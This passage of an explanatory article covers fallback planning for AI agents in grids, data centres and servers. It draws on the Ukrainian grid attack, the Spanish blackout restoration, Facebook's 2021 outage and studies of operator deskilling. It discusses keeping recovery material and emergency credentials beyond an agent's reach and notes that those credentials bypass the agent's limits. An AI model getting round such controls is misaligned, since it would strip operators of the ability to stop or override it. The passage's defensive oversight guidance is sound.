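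The Australian agency's 2026 guidance on agents, written with partners including the US and Britain, applies to any organisation. It advises starting with low-risk tasks and prioritising reversibility and containment over efficiency. For a grid operator, that could mean letting an agent draft switching plans for a year before it operates any switches. But an agent that only drafts plans could not have connected the Spanish shunt reactors in time. For faults that develop within seconds, simple automatic controls with fixed rules are better than an agent or a person.

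### Falling back on people

Any plan to switch off an agent assumes that somebody or something else can do its work. Three Ukrainian electricity distributors had to fall back on manual operation in December 2015, after hackers took over their controls and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand, and most customers had power again within six hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual switches and the staff still knew how to use them.

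Restoration went less smoothly in Spain. Restarting a dead grid requires a black start, in which a power station starts without outside electricity and then supplies its surroundings. Several attempts failed, including in Galicia and Andalusia, and those regions had to wait for power from their neighbours. Voice communications also failed at distributors and power stations. The panel wants realistic black-start tests every three years, joint training for all companies involved, and at least 24 hours of voice communication that doesn't depend on the public telephone network.

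A fallback is useless if it relies on the system that failed, as Facebook's engineers found during an outage of about six hours on 4 October 2021. During maintenance, a bug in a checking program let through a faulty command, which disconnected the company's data centres from one another. The servers that tell the rest of the internet where to find Facebook were set to withdraw if they couldn't reach the data centres. That is the right response when one server has a bad connection, but this time all of them withdrew. The engineers' own tools also went down, so they had to travel to the data centres, where security against intruders slowed their work.

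The operator of an agent that runs servers should keep the recovery instructions, contact list and emergency credentials where the agent and its network can't affect them. A printed copy in a safe works if someone updates it whenever the system changes. Anyone who steals the emergency credentials can bypass every limit on the agent, so their use should set off an alarm.

Operators also have to stay able to take over. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) pointed out that automation removes the routine work that keeps operators' skills up, but leaves them to handle the hardest cases. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation off. The pilots could still handle the controls well, but many had trouble keeping track of their position and recognising instrument failures. This suggests that a person who takes over from an AI agent is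 more likely to misjudge the situation than to forget how to operate the controls.

Some evidence about AI also supports this. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics who had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found growths in 28.4 percent of patients before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent when they worked without it afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so a change in patients or workload might explain part of the fall.

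Regularly practising manual operation is fairly cheap where a manual mode exists. If AI control of cooling saves a data centre $1 million a year, running without it for one day a month gives up about $33,000 of the savings. Rare emergencies are harder to practise and call for a simulator. EPRI notes that Europe does not have a common requirement for grid operators to train on one, though some other critical sectors do require such training. Exercises should also include taking over from an agent stopped halfway through a change, because staff must first find out what it has already done.
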